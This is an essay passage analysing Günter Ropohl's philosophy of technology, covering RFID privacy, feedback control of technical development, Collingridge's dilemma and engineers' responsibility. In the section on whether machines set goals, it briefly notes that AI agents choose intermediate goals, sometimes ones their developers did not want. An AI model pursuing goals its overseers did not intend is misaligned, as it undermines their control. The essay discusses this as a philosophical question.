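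He also worried that computers push their users towards analytic rationality, the habit of taking problems apart and losing sight of the whole. This concern is easy to understand for the programs of 1991, because programmers had to break each task into explicit steps. Today's AI systems learn from examples and accept instructions in ordinary language, so their users feel much less of this pressure. Developers may still feel it, because they need something they can measure to train and test a system.

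The chapter's political ideas have aged better. Ropohl called information a public good. In the 2009 preface to *Allgemeine Technologie*, he wrote that he was glad to publish the book free online because knowledge belongs to everyone and technology had freed it from the paper readers used to pay for. But he also saw a danger of "control over meaning" (*Sinnbeherrschung*). The phrase suggests that whoever controls the flow of information can influence how other people understand the world. To counter this, he wanted citizens to become competent with computers and to have a democratic say in how the technology develops.

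His essay on innovation uses the example of RFID, small radio chips that shops can use in place of barcodes. A cashier has to scan each barcode, but a reader can register a whole trolley of chips at once, without contact. Ropohl imagined a chip in the sole of a shoe. At the till, the shop links the chip to the buyer's name, taken from the bank card. When the buyer later walks across a floor with a hidden reader, he unknowingly reveals his identity and the brand of his shoes. Ropohl also imagined doors that stay shut for anyone carrying a packet of cigarettes in his pocket.

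He then considered how the chips would affect each group. Suppliers of the chips would gain new business, and retailers would save on staff. Manufacturers would probably benefit if more efficient logistics covered the cost of the chips. Consumers would gain little more than proof of purchase when they returned faulty goods, and would lose much of their privacy. Ropohl had no real objection to chips that stayed inside a company. He demanded that shops remove all others at the sale unless the customer expressly wanted to keep them, and that the state require this by law if firms did not comply.

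To show that the danger was real, he remarked that people have seldom voluntarily given up an available use. This sounds like the technological imperative he rejected elsewhere. He can avoid the contradiction by saying that firms use such possibilities because they expect to profit, and that others can stop them. His own evidence supports this, since a large German department store withdrew its customer cards with personalised chips after fierce public protest.

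### Can a machine set its own goals?

By 2010 some sociologists were attributing agency to technology itself. Ropohl criticised one of them, Werner Rammert, for failing to make clear that people can transfer only parts of human action to artefacts. In his theory, they cannot transfer goal-setting. His claim that the power of things over their users is really the power of producers depends on this, because a machine with goals of its own would have a different kind of power.

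In 2010, Ropohl also thought that large areas of learning, feeling and social life resist being turned into algorithms, and he added "fortunately". He mocked theorists who saw nothing but information by pointing out that no computer could make him coffee or take him anywhere. That is true of a computer on its own, but much less true of one that controls a coffee machine or a car.

AI agents make the exception for goals harder to defend. A person gives an agent a broad task, and the agent chooses many intermediate goals itself, sometimes ones its developers did not want. Ropohl could reply that these are only means to an end that a person has set, just as an employee makes many decisions in carrying out an employer's wishes. But in the same 2010 essay he wrote that "means" and "ends" are relative terms that have meaning only within a particular context of action. A means for the person who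 set the task may therefore be an end in the agent's next step, and it becomes hard to distinguish choosing means from setting goals.

Ropohl conceded that some artefacts escape human control, but insisted that they were not the rule. For those cases, his exception is more persuasive as a claim about responsibility than as a limit on what machines can do. Even if a system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, people decided to build and use it.

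## Can a society steer a technology it cannot predict?

Ropohl conceded to the pessimists that nobody can forecast technical development. In the 2009 edition of *Allgemeine Technologie*, he writes that people can at best explain it afterwards. Some observers inferred that society cannot steer technology either. Ropohl called them faint-hearted and their conclusion hasty. He still had to answer them, because a technology that follows no inner law could be beyond anyone's control, as the weather is.

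Ropohl had long worked on the question of steering technology. In the table of contents of *Technologische Aufklärung*, he ended the keywords for the first chapter with the ethical and political steering of technology, and in those for the fourth he connected steering with human needs. He discussed the subject at length in a 1996 book and summarised the argument in *Allgemeine Technologie*.

### How an invention reaches the market

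Ropohl thought that earlier theories failed because each relied on a single factor, such as research, demand, profit or social negotiation. He combined these factors in eight hypotheses:

1. An individual makes an invention by connecting a technical possibility with a use.
2. An invention can become an innovation, a product on the market, only if a producing firm takes notice of it.
3. New possibilities and unmet needs are necessary for an innovation, but only a firm's expectation of adequate profit is sufficient.
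4. Even then, the number, quality and speed of innovations depend on how skilled and committed the firm's people are and how they work together.
5. Innovations in other firms may affect the process, so the finished product can differ markedly from the original idea.
6. What people discover, want and design depends on the state of knowledge, but also on their culture and on the guiding images their society holds.
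7. Where firms know too little or expect too little profit, the state has to step in, for example with subsidies or guaranteed sales.
8. The weight of each factor differs from case to case, so the hypotheses explain developments afterwards but do not forecast them.

The third and eighth hypotheses do not fit together well. If the expectation of profit were sufficient for innovation, one could forecast many innovations by asking firms what they expect to earn. The fourth hypothesis helps a little, since it leaves open how good the innovation will be and when it will come.

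A bigger worry is that the scheme can fit almost any outcome if the weights can be chosen anew for each case. Ropohl called his hypotheses sketches that others still had to make more precise and test. He also admitted that he had not done the necessary case studies himself, because theory interested him more.

### Explaining without predicting

Ropohl disputed the view, long held by philosophers of science, that a good explanation is also a forecast. He argued that this is true only where few factors operate and their influence is stable. Astronomers, for example, can use Kepler's laws to explain the last eclipse and predict the next one. When many factors interact and their influence fluctuates, an investigator can often determine afterwards what each contributed, but can seldom predict it.

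Ropohl's example is the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. We now know that tax law did much to spread it. The device already existed in the early 1980s, but nobody could have reliably predicted its success. Forecasters could not be sure whether the state would offer tax incentives, or whether manufacturers would spread the device themselves by cutting prices sharply.

The tax incentive example supports Ropohl's position more than he seems to have noticed. An observer could not have predicted the incentive, but the government chose it. Technology is hard to forecast partly because people have yet to choose what to do about it, and that is no reason to think their choices will have no effect.

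Competition makes forecasting even harder. When many people pursue the same goal independently, their actions may combine to produce a result none of them wanted. In an essay on engineers' responsibility in *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie*, edited by Matthias Maring (2009), Ropohl gives the example of a motorway jam, which no single driver causes or could prevent.

Firms often compete to establish their own version of the same innovation. In one extreme case, a single firm wins and the others give up. In another, they all agree on a compromise that matches none of the original designs. Game theory can sometimes explain the outcome afterwards, but according to Ropohl it is rarely possible to tell beforehand which kind of game the firms are playing, let alone how it will end. He called his view "technological emergentism" because the interaction of the parts produces a result that nobody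 could derive from the parts alone.

### Steering by results

Ropohl's central argument depends on a distinction between two meanings of "steering". In the first, someone uses a causal law to predict what an intervention will do and then carries it out, which requires an exact forecast. In the second, which engineers call feedback control (*Regelung*), someone watches the result, compares it with a goal and adjusts the causes when the two differ. Watt's governor works in the second way. It opens the valve whenever the steam engine slows down, so nobody has to predict when a factory will connect another loom.

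Ropohl concluded that society can steer technology without a detailed forecast. It needs to know which factors influence the technology, and it then varies them by trial and error.

Ropohl applied this to environmental technology. On his model, a responsible authority looks at how far development has come and then acts on the factors that contribute to it, whereas someone who thinks that such technology grows by itself can only wait for it. The authority can fund more ecological research, which creates new possibilities, reward inventors, who connect these possibilities with uses, and lower taxes for firms that make clean equipment, which raises the profit they expect. Each measure corresponds to one of the conditions in his hypotheses. He added that governments already did some of this, with visible effects.

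An invented case with invented numbers shows how the method works:

- **Target.** A country's boilers emit 100,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Parliament wants to bring this down to 70,000 tonnes within six years, in equal steps, and introduces a tax of €100 per tonne.
- **Measured shortfall.** After two years emissions should be 90,000 tonnes, but inspectors measure 97,000. They find that a filter costs about €150 for every tonne it removes, so most owners prefer to pay the tax.
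- **Changed tax.** Parliament raises the tax to €180.
- **New measurement.** After four years emissions should be 80,000 tonnes and are in fact 82,000. The gap has shrunk from 7,000 tonnes to 2,000, and parliament can now decide whether to adjust the tax again.

Nobody here had to predict which filter would succeed or who would invent it, but parliament did need the causal knowledge that a higher tax would lower emissions, and roughly how soon. Suppose owners took three years to install a filter and parliament checked after one. It would see hardly any effect, raise the tax again, and perhaps bankrupt firms that had already ordered their filters. Feedback control therefore replaces a detailed forecast with a much cruder one. This makes Ropohl's distinction between steering by causes and steering by effects a bit too sharp, although his conclusion still holds.

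Steering by results also depends on whether the people being regulated tamper with the measurements. Sand (2021), in *RRI und Postwachstumsökonomie als Herausforderungen für die Technikfolgenabschätzung*, mentions the German diesel scandal as a possible example of state-ordered checks that failed to avert harm. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test was running. The authorities were comparing results with a goal, as Ropohl recommends, but the results were false. Unlike a steam engine controlled by a governor, a firm can deceive its regulator, so a society that steers by results needs inspectors who are independent of the firms they inspect.

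### What to steer towards

Feedback control needs a goal but does not supply one. The Association of German Engineers lists eight values in its guideline 3780 on technology assessment: functionality, economic efficiency, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, the development of personality, and the quality of society.

The list is useful because it keeps engineers from considering only functionality and cost. But no list can determine how much prosperity a society should give up for cleaner air. In the boiler example, somebody had to choose 70,000 tonnes over the healthier but more expensive 50,000. Ropohl wanted to tie industry to democratically legitimated values of the good life, so in his view this choice belongs to politics.

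In Ropohl's account, the state can order or forbid something, impose financial penalties, pay subsidies, or try to persuade people with information. Some of these instruments require more knowledge than others. To ban a substance, a government has to be fairly sure that people can do without it, whereas a tax lets each firm find out what it can replace. Taxes therefore suit trial and error, except where a single error would be catastrophic. Ropohl insisted that authorities must be able to correct their interventions if these don't have the expected effects.

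### Does the moon landing prove the point?

Ropohl considered the Apollo programme the most convincing evidence that society can steer technical development. In 1961 the American president set a national goal of landing astronauts on the moon before the end of the decade, and the first astronauts landed there in 1969.

Apollo shows that technology does not always go its own way, but it is weak evidence about cars, telephones or packaging. The American government set the goal, paid for the work and was the only customer. Everybody could tell whether the programme had succeeded, and success did not depend on what millions of buyers did with the product. Most of the difficulties that Ropohl's theory describes, such as rival firms, uncertain demand and the combined effect of mass use, hardly arose. The programme fits his seventh hypothesis, in which the state supplies the money and guarantees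 the sale because no firm expects an adequate profit.

Ropohl's example of the catalytic converter is better evidence of steering. A change in the tax made a large difference, even though the state did not buy the cars and many manufacturers and millions of drivers were involved. But the steering was modest, because the converter already existed and let people drive as before. Persuading them to drive less would have been a harder test.

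Petermann (1992), in *Weg von TA*, warned against overestimating how far technologies can be shaped. He pointed to the "momentum" that large technical systems acquire and to the stubbornness of the people and organisations involved. Ropohl would have readily accepted the point about stubbornness, but momentum is more awkward for him because it builds up over time.

### When correction comes too late

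The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it has become slow and expensive. This problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, is a serious objection to feedback control, which acts only after a result has been measured.

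In 1985 Ropohl criticised existing technology assessment as "reactive" because it began only after a technology had taken shape. According to Petermann, he wanted an "innovative" assessment (*innovative Technikbewertung*) that would influence a technology while engineers were still developing it. He also complained that assessors studied consequences without first developing a theory of technical change.

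Petermann thought that much of what these critics demanded was already a goal of technology assessment. The American congressman Emilio Daddario, who promoted technology assessment in the 1960s, had wanted assessors to identify effects "in advance of their crystallization". Petermann admitted that assessors often failed to do so in practice. But telling them to identify effects early would not help much if they had already been trying to.

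Petermann's second objection is more fundamental. Historians can fairly easily reconstruct which interests and decisions shaped an old technology because they have the records. Assessors of a new technology have no such records, so they can offer at most a plausible argument about what might happen. A theory drawn from past cases may therefore be of little use at the stage when Ropohl wanted to apply it.

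Ropohl's later position strengthens this objection. In Petermann's account, he hoped in 1985 that case studies and better theory would make forecasting more manageable. In 2009 he wrote that even a fully developed theory would never permit reliable forecasts, which removes one reason for confidence in early intervention. He summed up his advice in a German play on words, that we must forestall what we cannot foresee. But it is hard to forestall something without any idea of what it will be.

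He could answer that some effects are foreseeable. Engineers can calculate an engine's exhaust before anybody sells the engine, and in the essay in Maring's volume he asked them to list such side effects routinely. If they suspect harm but cannot judge it, as with electromagnetic radiation, they should say so and press for specialists to examine it. He also thought the developers of the mobile phone could have imagined that people would make calls everywhere and would need rules about when and where they may do so. That is plausible for noise on trains, but less so for the effects of phones on friendship or politics.

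Early assessment can catch effects that follow from how a device works, and feedback can catch many of those that depend on how people use it. The worst effects are those that nobody can calculate in advance or reverse later. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct. Ropohl asked for correctable interventions, and his argument would be stronger if he had asked for correctable technologies too.

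### The dispute with Armin Grunwald

Between 2007 and 2009, Ropohl and Armin Grunwald argued in a German journal of technology assessment about how much theory an assessor needs. Grunwald and four colleagues had published first steps towards a theory of the field and invited comments. In *Theorie der Technisierung*, Ropohl (2007) objected that a theory of technology assessment is incomplete unless it explicitly considers how technology arises and how people use it. He compared such a theory to a theory of medical practice that neglects health.

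Grunwald (2008), in *Theorie der TA als Theorie der Technisierung?*, rejected the comparison. By Ropohl's account, Grunwald held that a theory of medical practice must cover health, and that a theory of technology assessment likewise includes a diagnosis of how technology and society are related. Turning it into a theory of technisation, he argued, would narrow it to a technical point of view. He conceded that he and his colleagues had not yet examined technology and technisation closely enough, but he also accused Ropohl of having a "machine model of society".

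In his 2009 answer, Ropohl seized on the concession because he had complained of this very omission. He denied wanting to replace one theory with the other and said only that neither could do without the other. He found the charge about machines absurd and referred Grunwald to the chapter in *Technologische Aufklärung* on the machine metaphor, which deals with the false conclusions such metaphors can lead to. He had also repeatedly stressed the differences between technical objects and society elsewhere.

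Ropohl was right on the main point. As he remarked about another contributor to the debate, nobody can design measures to influence innovation without a model of the people and actions they target. In the boiler example, parliament chose the right correction because inspectors had found out why owners were not buying filters.

But this knowledge can be quite local. In a footnote, Ropohl asked which doctor has an explicit concept of health. He meant the question as a point against Grunwald, but it also suggests that people, perhaps including assessors, can do good practical work without a general theory. A general theory also brings assumptions, and Alpsancar traces Ropohl's assumptions to his diagnosis of his time.

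The criticism that Ropohl models society as a machine is unfair, because he describes people setting goals and quarrelling over them. But it does identify a risk in the language of control. A government that sees society as a machine to be regulated may forget that citizens can object to the goal.

Ropohl and Grunwald also drew different lessons from uncertainty. Ropohl warned in 2009 that assessors should deal with the consequences they can estimate before retreating into a "theory of not-knowing". Grunwald (2015), in *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, asked what assessors can still offer when they have no good grounds for anticipating consequences. He proposed a hermeneutic, or interpretive, approach. As Sand explains it, assessors study the role that visions of the future play in present debates, whether or not those visions are likely to come true.

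These approaches could complement each other. Before a technology exists, there is nothing to measure, so it makes sense to ask why people are promising or dreading it. Once people use it, researchers can measure its effects with Ropohl's method.

### Who may correct?

Engineers are usually the first to notice that something is going wrong. Ropohl began his essay on their responsibility with the Berlin Congress Hall, part of whose roof collapsed in May 1980, killing one person and injuring four. An engineer who played a leading part in building it had recognised by 1973 that it needed repairs, and he told his company's board several times, in person and in writing. The company told him to keep quiet, relations soured, and he eventually took early retirement under a settlement in the labour court. In terms of feedback control, the engineer had detected the deviation in time, but those who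 could have corrected it would not listen.

Ropohl therefore wanted the law to protect engineers from dismissal if they refused work or alerted the public for reasons of conscience. He also called for a neutral ombudsman they could turn to first. He complained that the engineers' association had promised such support in its 2002 ethical principles but had done nothing about it by 2008.

Still, he did not want engineers to decide alone. They know only part of what matters, most of them have to follow an employer's instructions, and they have no more right than other citizens to decide what is good for everyone. He thought that difficult cases require political discussion among everyone who takes part in a technology or is affected by it, and that nobody may impose technical risks on people against their will. Taken literally, this last rule would let a single resident block a railway. He must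 have meant something looser, such as a fair procedure in which those at risk have a real say.

Assessors do not have this authority either. Sand quotes Grunwald's view that they may advise decision-makers but must not decide themselves. Ropohl assigned coordination to the institutions of the state because he thought technical development too important to the whole society to leave to the firms that produce it. This fits his argument that producers hold a hidden power over users, but it also assumes that the state will use its power for the public, and he was not very confident of that. At the end of the essay he wrote that individuals are overburdened with responsibility for technology, companies are unwilling to take it on, and law and politics are indecisive.

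### Firms that operate across borders

A national government has less control over a company that can move its factories or sell from abroad. Ropohl noted in 2009 that many producers were growing into transnational corporations that stood beside or even above states. He concluded that an international technology policy was necessary, with instruments similar to those states use at home.

Ropohl deliberately translated the English phrase "global governance" as *Weltherrschaft*, "world domination". He wrote that humanity had to choose between leaving this to uncontrolled economic powers and establishing a democratically legitimated "world domestic policy". He did not explain who would set the goals of such a policy or enforce them. The UN General Assembly, the nearest thing to a world parliament, cannot levy taxes or pass laws that bind companies.

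However, international feedback control can work without a world government. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they tightened the limits several times as scientists reported new measurements. But relatively few companies made these chemicals, and they were able to develop substitutes. Where a technology earns more money and has no obvious replacement, governments have a stronger motive to let their own firms continue and hope other countries will correct the problem.
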